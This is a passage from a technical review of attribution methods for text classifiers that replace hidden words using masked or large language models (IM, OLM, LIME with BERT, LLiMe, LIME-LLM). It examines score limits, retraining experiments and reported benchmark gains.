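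The comparison is still relevant to the original claim because Kim and colleagues used human sentiment tags as evidence for IM. Their evidence was an advantage over [PAD], which doesn't extend to deletion.

### Ten candidates instead of hundreds

One objection to the whole retest is that it did not use IM as published. It kept only ten candidates, which saved a great deal of computation because ROAR requires a score for every token in the training set. But the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the original ones, not much higher than the 0.64 that Harbecke found on SST-2 between deletion and [UNK], which are two different methods.

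Ten candidates probably cover the smallest share of the probability where many words would fit. This is often true of the adjectives that carry a review's sentiment, so the approximation is likely to be worst for some of the words that matter most.

Pham and colleagues reply that the results barely change. They ran the original version in both of the tests that remove top-scored words:

| Test on SST-2 | IM, original threshold | IM, ten candidates | Deletion |
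|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes words | 0.4783 | 0.4732 | 0.4241 |
| Replaces words with BERT's | 0.4824 | 0.4922 | 0.5065 |

The approximation cannot have caused the reversal, because the original version of IM also beats deletion in one test and loses to it in the other. In the deletion test, the original version does slightly worse than the version with ten candidates.

The reply is less convincing for the other comparisons. Pham and colleagues checked the approximation only in the two tests they consider biased. Their conclusion that IM is no better than deletion depends on ROAR and the human highlights, for which they used only ten candidates. In the test with BERT's words, the approximation made IM's result worse by 0.010, leaving it 0.014 ahead of deletion. A comparable loss in ROAR could have hidden a small advantage for IM, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large one, because even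 with ten candidates IM did about as well as deletion.

### The effect of deleting one word

Pham and colleagues give two reasons why IM did not do better. First, it assigns scores near zero to words that BERT can easily predict, regardless of how the classifier uses them. Second, deleting a single word does little harm, so a more natural replacement has little to fix.

To support the second reason, they measured how far accuracy falls when a text loses one token. On SST, it fell by 3.52 points after deletion and by 2.20 points after replacement with BERT's words. The figures were 4.92 and 4.86 points on e-SNLI, and 1.10 and 0.24 points on MultiRC. Natural replacements reduced the loss by at most 1.3 points. This is direct evidence that deleting one token rarely makes a sentence strange enough to cause a wrong answer from these classifiers.

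Accuracy changes only when the predicted class does, so it doesn't show that the scores are undistorted. In the "great fun" example, [PAD] gave a comma a high score without changing the classification.

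## What the masked model's own expectations put into the scores

Words that BERT can easily guess score close to zero under IM because the average over replacements includes the original word. Pham and colleagues give these near-zero scores as one of their two explanations for IM's results.

### The limit on a predictable word's score

Write f for the classifier's probability for the original text and q for the probability that BERT gives to the original word. Let a be the classifier's average output over all the other candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Then

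average over replacements = q × f + (1 − q) × a

OLM's score is f minus this average, which simplifies to

score = (1 − q) × (f − a)

The leftover probability, 1 − q, comes entirely from BERT. The contrast, f − a, depends on how the classifier responds to the alternatives and on the probabilities BERT assigns to them.

Because a cannot be negative, the average is at least q × f, so the drop in probability is at most (1 − q) × f. With q = 0.81, no classifier can produce a drop of more than 0.19. Because a cannot exceed 1, the score cannot fall below −(1 − q) × (1 − f).

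IM measures the same change in log-odds, which gives a different limit:

largest IM score = log₂( (1 − q × f) / (q × (1 − f)) )

As f approaches 1, this limit grows without bound:

| Probability of the original word (q) | Largest drop in probability, f = 0.99 | Largest IM score, f = 0.80 | Largest IM score, f = 0.99 | Largest IM score, f = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.495 | 2.6 bits | 6.7 bits | 13.3 bits |
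| 0.81 | 0.188 | 1.1 bits | 4.6 bits | 11.2 bits |
| 0.9877 | 0.012 | 0.09 bits | 1.2 bits | 7.0 bits |
| 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.002 bits | 0.04 bits | 2.0 bits |

Pham and colleagues found that when BERT's first guess is the original word, the guess has an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86, depending on the dataset. They conclude that the score of such a word cannot exceed 0.19. This limit holds for the average OLM score of the words BERT guesses correctly, but not for every individual word, because the probability varies from word to word. It also does not hold for IM. They describe their scores as lying between −1 and 1, but they report IM scores for single words as high as 11.69, for "diluted" in the documentary review.

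The broader point still holds for words that BERT is almost certain about. With q = 0.9997 and f = 0.99, the IM score cannot exceed 0.04 bits. This limit is weaker when the classifier is very confident, which is not rare, since two of the five SST-2 sentences with full lists of scores in the paper had a probability above 0.999.

The same limit means that BERT gave a low probability to any word with a high score. In the documentary review, f was 0.80 and the average with "least" masked was about 0.008, so BERT gave "least" a probability of at most about 0.01.

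### How often BERT guesses the word

Pham and colleagues hid one word at a time and recorded BERT's first guess. The table lists the results alongside the average absolute score and coverage, the share of tokens that each method highlights. For e-SNLI, one coverage figure uses words marked by at least two people, and the other uses words marked by three.

| Measure | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
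| First guess is the original word | 49% | 59% | 65% |
| The same, only for words that people marked | 41% | 43% | 69% |
| Average probability of a correct first guess | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Average size of deletion scores | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Average size of IM scores | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Coverage of deletion | 40% | 19% / 10% | 27% |
| Coverage of IM | 30% | 21% / 14% | 6% |
| Share of tokens that people marked | 37% | 18% / 9% | 16% |

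BERT guesses more words correctly in longer texts, presumably because they provide more context. On SST and e-SNLI, it is less accurate on the words that people marked as important, but it still guesses more than 40% of them correctly. When its first guess is wrong, the original word's probability is at most 0.5, so the limit on the drop in probability is at least half of f. The limit therefore matters mainly for the words that BERT guesses correctly.

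According to Pham and colleagues, predictable words get small scores, which lead to low coverage. The results on SST and MultiRC fit this explanation, but those on e-SNLI do not. BERT correctly predicts more words on e-SNLI than on SST, yet IM's scores there are as large as deletion's and its coverage is higher.

The contrast with the alternatives may explain the exception. On e-SNLI, replacing one token with BERT's words reduced accuracy almost as much as deleting it. If that test used BERT's first guess, as the paper's other tests did, about 59% of the replacements left the word unchanged. The other 41% would then have caused the whole 4.86-point loss, an average of about 12 points where the word changed. The same calculation gives about 4 points on SST and less than 1 on MultiRC.

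Replacing one word can easily turn a contradiction into an entailment, as when "orange" replaces "apple" in one of two sentences about juice. On e-SNLI, a large change in the prediction could therefore make up for a small probability left for alternative words. In MultiRC's long paragraphs, both the change and the probability are probably small.

### "Hot air balloons"

The clearest example in *Double Trouble* is a contradictory pair from e-SNLI. In the premise, a group of people "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", and in the hypothesis they "prepare cars for racing". When the words are hidden one at a time, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, "air" 0.9877 and "balloons" 0.9628. IM scores all three near zero, although people would probably name the balloons as a reason for the contradiction.

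Each word is predictable mainly because the other two are still there. IM never removes the whole phrase, so the three scores do not measure how much the phrase matters.

For "hot", the limit alone keeps the score near zero unless the classifier is extremely confident. The limits are higher for the other two words, at 1.2 bits for "air" and 2.3 bits for "balloons" when f = 0.99. Their near-zero scores may also depend on the alternatives. BERT's next suggestions are "water" for "air", and "balloon" and "engines" for "balloons". None of these turns the balloons into cars, so the classifier's answer presumably stays the same.

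In tasks with two sentences, BERT processes both together, so it can also predict a hidden word by copying it from the other sentence. In another pair, the premise has two farmers working on "a piece of John Deere equipment", and the hypothesis repeats the phrase. BERT gave "equipment" a probability of 0.9877 and "John" at least 0.97. A classifier for this task might well rely on shared words as evidence of entailment, but IM is likely to score these words low.

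### A classifier with a random last layer

If a method explains a classifier, its scores should change when the classifier does. Pham and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of the last layer with random ones, using three classifiers for SST-2 and three for e-SNLI. They then compared each token's score before and after:

| Measure | Deletion | IM |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that change sign, SST-2 | 71.4% | 62.3% |
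| Scores that change sign, e-SNLI | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| Average size of the change, SST-2 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Average size of the change, e-SNLI | 0.26 | 0.16 |

IM's scores change less by both measures on both datasets. In the balloon example, the scores for all three words stayed near zero with three different random layers.

The formula predicts the smaller changes. BERT's probabilities do not depend on the classifier, so changing the classifier changes the contrast but not the leftover probability. If the leftover probability is 0.0003, almost any change to the classifier will have little effect on the score.

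The leftover probability does not explain the difference in signs. It is never negative, so it can shrink a score but cannot determine its sign. The sign depends only on whether f is above or below a, as it does for log-odds. A predictable word's score can therefore change sign as easily as any other word's, unless it rounds to zero.

It's also not clear that more sign changes are better. If the random layer happened to swap the classifier's positive and negative outputs, every score would change sign, but the ranking of words by the size of their scores could stay the same. If the new signs had no relation to the old ones and both signs were equally common, about half of the scores would change sign. With only three classifiers for each dataset, the gap of 6 to 9 points could depend on which random layers were drawn. The size of the changes is better evidence that part of an IM score does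 not come from the classifier.

### Four replacement distributions

Kim and colleagues changed the language model and kept the classifier fixed. They explained the BERT classifier for SST-2 with four replacement distributions:

- a uniform distribution, which gives each of the 30,522 tokens the same probability
- word frequencies in the training data, which ignore the context
- pretrained BERT
- BERT after two further epochs of masked-word training on SST-2

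In the examples, the uniform distribution appeared not to explain the predictions accurately, and word frequencies appeared to do only slightly better. With pretrained BERT, important words received high scores, but so did "film" and "movie". After the extra training, the score for "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and the score for "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321.

The classifier and the sentences were the same, so the whole measured difference in attribution scores came from the language model. A model trained on many film reviews gives the word "film" a high probability. If scores are small and the alternatives stay fixed, a 37-fold fall in the score would require the probability left for other words to shrink by about the same factor, for example from 0.37 to 0.01. The alternatives probably changed too. If "movie" becomes the main alternative to "film", the contrast will also be small.

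Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations become more accurate as the language model gets closer to the real distribution of texts. But their evidence is that the scores look more reasonable, which concerns plausibility rather than accuracy. If the classifier did respond to "film", perhaps because critics use the word more often about films they like, the extra training could hide that response.

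The four distributions also show a trade-off. Under the uniform distribution, q is about 0.00003, so predictability barely limits any score, but nearly every altered sentence is nonsense. A well-trained language model produces natural sentences because it concentrates its probability on a few words, and this concentration limits the scores.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) reports that BERT's predictions were too concentrated to be useful. In preliminary experiments, BERT gave nearly all the probability to one or a few very common words. Spreading the probability more evenly made the replacements unpredictably ungrammatical.

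### How the alternatives set the sign

IM's negative score for "bit" in "a bit disappointing" depends on BERT assigning high probability to stronger words, such as "very". If BERT had assigned more probability to milder words, the sign could have been different.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier's probability for the negative class is 0.95 with "bit", 0.99 with "very" and 0.93 with "little". BERT gives "bit" a probability of 0.5. If "very" has 0.3 and "little" 0.2, the average for the alternatives is 0.966 and the score for "bit" is −0.008. If "very" has 0.1 and "little" 0.4, the average is 0.942 and the score is +0.004. The word then supports the classification instead of opposing it, even though the sentence and the classifier are the same.

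OLM's high score for "forced" has a similar cause. A language model that gave more weight to "thoroughly condescending" might have predicted mostly insults instead of words like "warm" and "wonderful", and the score would have been much lower.

A negative score for "bit" makes sense as a comparison with likely alternatives, but it does not mean that the classifier treats "bit" as a positive word.

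### Negation, stereotypes and split words

Language models have other tendencies that could affect the scores. Researchers have documented several by measuring the language models, not the attribution scores, so the effects described below are inferences.

BERT's predictions often change little when a sentence is negated. *What BERT is not* (2019) lists the larger BERT model's top predictions as "bird" and "robin" for "A robin is a ___", and "robin" and "bird" for "A robin is not a ___". World knowledge may outweigh the negation in such sentences, so Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, used texts in which the context rules out a word. For example, in a text that follows their pattern, "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to dance. She is happy to ___", repeating "dance" would contradict the first sentence.

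The test verbs were chosen because each model repeated them when neither sentence had a negation. BERT base still repeated the verb in 98.8% of cases when only the first sentence had a negation, and in 96.4% when only the second did. Adding "very" instead of a negation reduced repetition more, to 74.5%, even though "very" doesn't rule out the verb. RoBERTa large did much better, repeating the ruled-out verb in 17.2% and 35.3% of cases, respectively.

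Suppose a classifier is deciding whether "She is happy to dance" contradicts the first sentence. It returns 0.95 for contradiction, and an average of 0.10 when other verbs replace "dance". If BERT fails to account for the negation and gives "dance" a probability of 0.80, the word's OLM score is 0.17. A language model that accounted for the negation might give "dance" a probability of 0.05, which would raise the score to 0.81, so BERT's error would hide the importance of the word that creates the contradiction.

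These numbers are invented, and a model's first guess does not show how much probability the model assigns to it. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) reports that BERT's probabilities seem generally lower in negated sentences, even when the negation doesn't change its guesses. The effect on scores may therefore be smaller than the repetition rates suggest.

Balkır and colleagues argue that, because of stereotypes, the name of a social group can lead a language model to fill the rest of a sentence with hateful text. A hate-speech classifier then correctly detects hate speech, and the group's name appears to be the cause of its prediction.

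The same tendency could distort the score of an insult. Suppose a classifier returns 0.95 for the same insult aimed at two different groups. For one group, the language model mostly proposes other insults, and the classifier's output with these substitutes averages 0.90. For the other, it proposes harmless words, and the average is 0.30. If q is 0.1 in both cases, the insult scores 0.045 for the first group and 0.585 for the second. A reader might conclude that the classifier treats the groups differently, when the difference comes from the language model. Balkır and colleagues do not measure how often this happens.

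Words that the tokenizer splits raise a more technical problem. BERT's tokenizer divides "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) point out in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that "so" is easy to predict when the other two pieces are visible, even if "souvenir" is a surprising word in the sentence. They found that scoring a whole sentence by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens greatly overestimates the probability of split words.

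IM hides one token at a time, so it should have the same problem. Each piece of a rare word would have a q close to 1 and a score close to zero, so the word could vanish from the explanation. OLM should avoid this because it hides whole words. BERT's tokenizer splits about 8% of the words in two general collections of English text, and RoBERTa's splits about a quarter.

Kauf and Ivanova solve the problem for sentence ratings by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. The equivalent for IM would be to score all the pieces together, using the chain rule that Kim and colleagues provide. Kauf and Ivanova's correction raised BERT base's result on a test of grammatical knowledge only from 84.2 to 84.7, so the average effect may be small, but it could still be large for a text whose key word is rare.

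### Probabilities that fit no joint distribution

A masked language model's conditional probabilities may not fit any single joint distribution, as the "yes" and "no" example in *CONTESTS* illustrated. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* measures this problem in RoBERTa with groups of four word pairs, such as "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs" at the start of a sentence about pets.

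Eight conditional probabilities connect these pairs, such as the probability of "cats" after "Brown" or of "White" before "dogs". In any joint distribution, they must satisfy an equation, so seven of them determine the eighth. Across 7,431 such groups, the natural logarithms of the calculated probability and the one from RoBERTa differed by an average of 0.836 for the base model and 0.792 for the large one. A difference of 0.8 means that one probability is about 2.2 times the other. In some cases, the calculated probability was greater than 1.

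This figure overstates the error in a typical probability, because the calculation combines the errors in all eight probabilities. If these errors were independent and of similar size, each would be about 0.8 / √8 = 0.28, or a factor of 1.3. Dividing a word's probability of 0.6 by that factor would give 0.45 and raise the limit on its OLM score from 0.40 × f to 0.55 × f.

A single-token score needs only one conditional distribution, so it is well defined even if the language model is inconsistent. But inconsistency is a problem for the claim that marginalization follows the rules of probability, because the scores for two words in a sentence may rest on distributions that could not both be correct. No one seems to have measured how much this changes attribution scores.

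Making the model's conditional probabilities consistent with each other may be a partial remedy. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) constructs joint distributions for two tokens that agree with the model's conditional probabilities as closely as possible. The single-token probabilities from these joint distributions occasionally predicted text better than the original ones. The replacement distribution might improve in the same way, at least for pairs of words.

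### Added information and reliance

The limit on predictable words' scores is a flaw only if a score is meant to show what the classifier relies on. Harbecke and Alt describe the OLM score as the value of the information that a word adds for the model. On that reading, "hot" in "hot air balloons" should score near zero, because the rest of the text already implies it.

Zintgraf and colleagues intended the same effect for images. Their method gives a pixel a high score only if it is relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. They faulted the earlier method, which ignores the neighbours, for giving high scores to easily predicted pixels. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for generative models that also treats a token's value as unknown to measure the information it contributes.

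A classifier can rely completely on a word that adds no information. Imagine one that returns 0.99 for contradiction whenever "hot" appears and 0.01 otherwise. If the masked model gives "hot" a probability of q = 0.9997, the word's OLM score is 0.0003, almost the same as the 0 it would get with a classifier that ignores it. Deleting "hot" would instead give scores of 0.98 for the first classifier and 0 for the second. A better language model would not make the OLM scores easier to tell apart, because it would give "hot" at least as high a probability.

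*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the same conflict for tabular data, comparing two ways of filling in a missing feature. The observational way uses values that fit the known features, as BERT does with words. The interventional way ignores the known features, much as Kim and colleagues' word frequencies ignore the surrounding words. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two agree only when the features are independent, and words in a sentence are far from independent.

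Two experiments with Shapley values show when interventional and observational scores are each useful. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Chen and colleagues replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with interventional rankings, because observational scores assigned importance to features that the model did not use. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. For a model trained on these data, observational scores identified more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they also assigned importance to genes that the model did not use but that were correlated with genes it did use.

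They conclude that interventional scores are true to the model, observational scores are true to the data, and most explanations should be true to the model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also describes interventional scores as useful for debugging, because they can distinguish a model that uses body weight from one that uses body mass index.

Their results do not transfer directly to IM and OLM, which remove one word at a time. If a model uses only the first of two features that always have the same value, observational Shapley values split the credit equally between them. Removing one feature at a time and inferring its value from the other gives both a score of zero, as happens to "hot", "air" and "balloons".

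Being true to the model also has a greater drawback for text, because ignoring the context produces strings such as "hot the balloons". These strings bring back the problem of unfamiliar inputs that marginalization was meant to solve.

The defence therefore justifies the scores as a measure of something other than faithfulness. Someone can reasonably use IM or OLM to find which words in a review carry new information for the classifier, but could entirely miss a shortcut, such as the classifier's dependence on a single word in a stock phrase. Kim and colleagues presented IM as a faithful explanation and a debugging tool, and for those purposes the reply is the stronger argument.

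### Leaving the original word out of the average

An obvious fix is to average only over candidates other than the original word. The score is then f − a, which is the OLM score divided by the leftover probability. For the imagined classifier that depends on "hot", the score would be 0.98 instead of 0.0003.

Pham and colleagues consider this repair but object that the remaining candidates have a total probability of about zero, so using them would produce the implausible text that the method was meant to avoid. The objection applies to "hot", whose most likely alternative, "compressed", has a probability of 0.0001. The new score would be more than 3,000 times the old one and would depend on how BERT divides the remaining 0.0003 of its probability among other words. BERT's estimates for such unlikely words may not be reliable.

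The objection is weaker for most other words. The alternatives to "balloons" have a total probability of 0.037, and about half of the words in SST are not BERT's first guess. But the repair has another problem for these words. The singular "balloon" has a probability of 0.028, about three quarters of that total, so the new score for "balloons" would mostly measure the effect of removing an "s". Similarly, "machinery" accounts for almost half of the alternatives to "equipment". If a classifier relies heavily on a word but responds the same way to its synonyms, the word's score would still be close to zero.

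To explain why a classifier flagged a text as hateful, Balkır and colleagues instead draw replacements from a version of GPT-2 that they trained to fill gaps using only harmless texts. An insult is unlikely in such texts, so the model should rarely produce the original word or a synonym. The replacements are more varied than BERT's and can be up to seven tokens long, but their quality is mixed and tends to fall as the number of gaps grows. The method also needs texts labelled with the opposite class. It would not help with a word like "hot" in "hot air balloons", which is just as predictable in harmless texts as in hateful ones.

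## Replacing many words at once, 2022 to 2026

Filling gaps with plausible words can help only if the gaps do harm, and one missing word does little. Pham and colleagues compared this with the harm done by LIME, an explanation method that deletes about half of the words on average. The losses of accuracy are in percentage points:

| Dataset | Accuracy on complete texts | Loss with one token deleted | Loss on LIME's texts |
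|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 87.83% | 3.52 | 16.38 |
| e-SNLI | 90.92% | 4.92 | 25.74 |
| MultiRC | 69.10% | 1.10 | 17.85 |

Natural replacements cannot recover all of this loss. Once "great" is removed, a review may contain no other sign of sentiment, and these figures do not separate the effect of missing information from the effect of broken sentences. But there is clearly more room for improvement than when only one word is removed.

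Removing many words also reduces the problem of predictable phrases. LIME removes all three words of "hot air balloons" in about a quarter of its samples, so BERT would have to predict them from the rest of the text instead of from each other.

### How LIME scores words

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default procedure. For a text with d different words, it works as follows:

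1. Draw a number s from 1 to d, with each number equally likely.
2. Choose s of the words at random and delete every occurrence of them.
3. Run the explained model on the remaining text and record its probability for the class.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times.
5. Give each sample a weight, which is lower if more words are missing.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

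If t is the share of words deleted, the weight is

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 × 0.25²) )

The weight is 0.98 when a tenth of the words are removed, 0.50 when half are removed and 0.02 when nine tenths are removed. For a text with 20 different words, samples lack 52.5% of them on average, or 31% when the average is weighted. The most damaged texts therefore have little influence, but LIME still relies heavily on texts with several gaps. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the constant 0.25, and they give an example where changing it reverses the sign of a word's score.

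A coefficient is roughly the average output with the word present minus the average output with it missing, as the other words vary between present and missing. Leave-one-out deletion makes the same comparison but keeps all the other words in place.

### Filling each gap with BERT's first guess

Pham and colleagues kept LIME's random masks but had BERT fill every gap with its most probable token before the classifier processed the text. They used 1,000 samples per text. Filling the gaps all at once or one at a time gave similar results.

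This ignores every candidate except the most probable one, so it is no longer marginalization. Using only the first guess can make a word look much less or much more important. In the invented "masterpiece" example, the first guess is "classic", with an output of 0.95 instead of the average of 0.69, so the score for "masterpiece" falls from 0.30 to 0.04. Under the other language model, whose first guess is "failure", the score rises from 0.57 to 0.94.

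Pham and colleagues justify the shortcut by saying that averaging would take too long and that the first guess already has a probability of at least 0.81. But 0.81 is the average for correct guesses with only one word hidden, and BERT is presumably less certain when much of the context is missing. Even if its first guess had a probability of 0.81 in each of ten gaps, the whole completion would have a probability of only about 0.12.

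Marginalization also doesn't require many completions of each mask. LIME's coefficients are linear in the recorded outputs, so if each output is correct on average, each coefficient is too. One could draw a single random word for each gap from BERT's predictions, and the random errors would largely cancel over many masks. This would take about as long as using BERT's top prediction. Filling the gaps one at a time would work best because the words would fit together, although BERT's inconsistent probabilities could make the result depend on the order.

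### Results after retraining

Pham and colleagues tested both versions on SST-2 with ROAR, which removes the top-scored words and retrains the classifier. They also fine-tuned BERT on SST-2's own sentences to predict missing words, and used it both as a third source of scores and in a third version of the test. The table gives the average accuracy of five retrained classifiers in percent, where lower is better. The last column repeats the results for leave-one-out deletion:

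| Test and share of tokens | LIME | LIME with BERT | LIME with fine-tuned BERT | Leave-one-out deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes words, 10% | 75.51 | 73.99 | 74.15 | 74.59 |
| Deletes words, 20% | 75.30 | 72.22 | 70.85 | 68.94 |
| Deletes words, 30% | 77.45 | 70.82 | 70.48 | 67.89 |
| Replaces words with BERT's, 10% | 78.14 | 74.13 | 76.19 | 76.79 |
| Replaces words with BERT's, 20% | 73.44 | 70.44 | 69.77 | 71.95 |
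| Replaces words with BERT's, 30% | 70.57 | 70.48 | 67.61 | 67.62 |
| Replaces words with fine-tuned BERT's, 10% | 78.83 | 75.78 | 76.08 | not tested |
| Replaces words with fine-tuned BERT's, 20% | 74.47 | 71.33 | 70.92 | not tested |
| Replaces words with fine-tuned BERT's, 30% | 72.18 | 68.76 | 71.08 | not tested |

LIME with BERT beats ordinary LIME in all nine comparisons, by 3 points or more in seven of them. The standard deviations are at most 1.3 points, so differences in retraining are unlikely to explain these gains. Using BERT's replacements helps even when the test deletes words, which should favour ordinary LIME if it favours either. This is the best evidence so far that plausible replacements can improve attribution scores.

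The largest gain, 77.45% against 70.82%, probably overstates the improvement. When the test deleted 30% of the tokens instead of 20%, accuracy for ordinary LIME rose by about 2 points. Removing more words should not make the task easier unless the choice of words reveals the label to the new classifier. Madsen and colleagues had warned that this leakage can make scores look less faithful than they are. When BERT replaced the same share of tokens, the gain was 0.09 points.

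LIME with BERT also does not clearly beat leave-one-out deletion. Each has the lower accuracy in three of the six tests they share, and the averages are 72.0% for LIME with BERT and 71.3% for deletion. For a 20-token sentence, deletion needs 21 runs of the classifier, while LIME needs 1,000 in these tests. These results suggest that BERT repairs much of the damage LIME does by deleting so many words, and that deleting one word at a time avoids most of that damage.

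LIME agreed slightly less with the words people marked in SST when it used BERT. The overlap fell from 0.319 to 0.317 and F1 from 0.568 to 0.557. Both versions agreed with people more than leave-one-out deletion did. The differences in plausibility between the two versions are too small to matter much.

Fine-tuning made BERT better at predicting the missing words in SST-2. Its average loss on 35,025 tokens fell from 3.50 to 3.29, so the probability of the correct word typically rose by about 23%. But the scores did not improve consistently. Retraining accuracy was better than with pretrained BERT in five tests and worse in four, and the overlap with human highlights fell to 0.313. This weakens Kim and colleagues' conclusion that explanations become more accurate as the language model gets closer to the real distribution of texts, although using only the first guess may have hidden a benefit.

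Results are less favourable for Anchors, a method that looks for a small set of words that is enough to keep the classification the same in most texts where the other words vary. Its official software can use BERT to supply those other words. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) reports that this took ten times as long as inserting a mask token, even on short texts, and gave no significant advantage. Many of the completed sentences were still meaningless.

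### Large language models as infillers

A larger language model should write more coherent sentences, and it can also follow instructions about what to write. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to address another weakness of LIME. LIME's samples contain only words from the original text, so they may all belong to the same class. If the explained model returns 0.99 for every sample, there is almost no variation for the linear model to fit.

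LLiMe has a large language model write variations of the text, guided by the classifier's output, until they cover all the classes. The variations can contain new words. LLiMe also returns the edits that would most influence the classification. But a free rewrite can change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the output.

LIME-LLM, from January 2026, tries to prevent this with a rule of one sample per mask. A mask specifies which words to replace, and the language model writes one completed text for it and leaves the other words alone. There are two ways to fill the gaps:

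- Neutral infilling chooses words that should preserve the label, such as "movie" for "film" in "a great film".
- Boundary infilling chooses words that should change it, such as "terrible" for "great". The result is a counterfactual, a similar text with a different label.

In the main experiments, one prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced ten samples of each kind. The linear fit gives more weight to samples that share more words with the original and are closer to it in meaning, as measured by sentence embeddings.

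Twenty samples are very few for a linear fit. For a sentence with 20 different words, the fit has 20 coefficients and an intercept, so many different sets of scores can fit the samples equally well. Which set the fit returns then depends on its penalty on large coefficients.

### The reported gain over LIME

LIME-LLM's developers tested it on BERT classifiers with 50 texts each from SST-2, CoLA and HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labeled hateful, offensive or normal. They used only texts that the classifier labeled correctly. They took only unacceptable sentences from CoLA and only hateful and offensive posts from HateXplain.

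The ground truth was the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. HateXplain includes these marks. For the other two datasets, two annotators provided them, apparently by checking a language model's suggestions. The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

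| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values by deleting groups of tokens. LIME-LLM's developers report gains over LIME of 34% on SST-2, 87% on HateXplain and 135% on CoLA. These percentages are large mainly because LIME's results are low. By the same calculation, random scores would be a 96% improvement over LIME on CoLA.

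Results so far below 0.5 mean that LIME systematically gave the marked words lower scores than the others. The developers attribute this to a lack of signal when words are deleted from an already unacceptable sentence. That would explain a result near 0.5, but not one of 0.255.

One possible cause is that the scores were for the wrong class. According to the LIME documentation, the user chooses which class to explain. For text, the default is class 1, which in CoLA means "acceptable", so words that make a sentence unacceptable would correctly get negative scores. On SST-2, the same setting would be right for positive reviews and wrong for negative ones, which would explain a result near 0.5. Reversing the signs would raise LIME's ROC-AUC to 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both above LIME-LLM's. This is only a guess, but the headline gain should not carry much weight until someone has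 ruled it out.

The other settings for LIME are uncertain too. The developers give 0.75 as the default kernel width, which controls how quickly the sample weights fall, but Mardaoui and Garreau give 25 for text. With 0.75, a sample missing one of 20 words would have a weight of about 0.003, so samples missing several words would have almost no effect on LIME's results.

Integrated gradients is a more useful comparison. LIME-LLM's ROC-AUC is higher by 0.016 to 0.058, a modest lead given only 50 texts per dataset. When measured by area under the precision-recall curve, integrated gradients is ahead on SST-2 (0.483 against 0.425) and slightly ahead on HateXplain, while LIME-LLM leads on CoLA. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the rewriting, so its result on that dataset means little. LLiMe took 11 hours to process the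 150 texts, compared with just under one hour for LIME-LLM.

### What the infiller adds to the scores

An infiller with instructions to preserve or change the label does not estimate an average over likely words. Suppose every possible completion either keeps the label or changes it. The average is then

average = P(keeps) × (average output if kept) + P(changes) × (average output if changed)

where P(keeps) and P(changes) are the probabilities of the two kinds of completion given the rest of the text. LIME-LLM writes equal numbers of both kinds, whatever these probabilities are.

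Suppose, with invented numbers, that "It's a masterpiece." has a positive probability of 0.99. Replacements for "masterpiece" that keep the label have a total probability of 0.95 and an average output of 0.95. Those that change it have a total probability of 0.05 and an average output of 0.05. The average over likely words is 0.905, so "masterpiece" scores 0.085. With equal numbers of both kinds, the average is 0.50 and the score is 0.49, nearly six times as high. Reweighting the samples could correct for this if the two total probabilities were known and the infiller sampled at random within each group, rather than picking the clearest example.

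The linearity of the fit makes it possible to describe the effect exactly. For each mask, the recorded output is the average over likely completions plus a difference due to the words the infiller chose. With the masks and sample weights fixed, each score is therefore the sum of two parts:

score = score fitted to the averages + score fitted to the differences

The differences are zero on average when the replacements are drawn at random from the right distribution, and the second part then shrinks as the number of samples grows. It generally doesn't shrink when the replacements are BERT's first guess or come from instructions to change the label. LIME-LLM's infiller also affects the sample weights, because they depend on the meaning of the completed text.

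The second part can change which word looks important. Suppose a classifier gives "a great film" a positive probability of 0.98. An infiller could write "a terrible film" (0.02) to change the label and "a great movie" (0.98) as the neutral version. A linear fit to these three texts gives "great" a score of 0.96 and "film" a score of 0. Another infiller could write "a great flop" (0.10) to change the label and "a fine film" (0.97) as the neutral version. Now "film" scores 0.88 and "great" scores 0.01. "Film" scores high because the infiller replaced it with an insult, even though the classifier may not rely on "film" at all.

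LIME-LLM's own results show that the choice of infiller matters. The classifiers and texts stayed the same while the developers changed the language model:

| Infiller | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.626 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |

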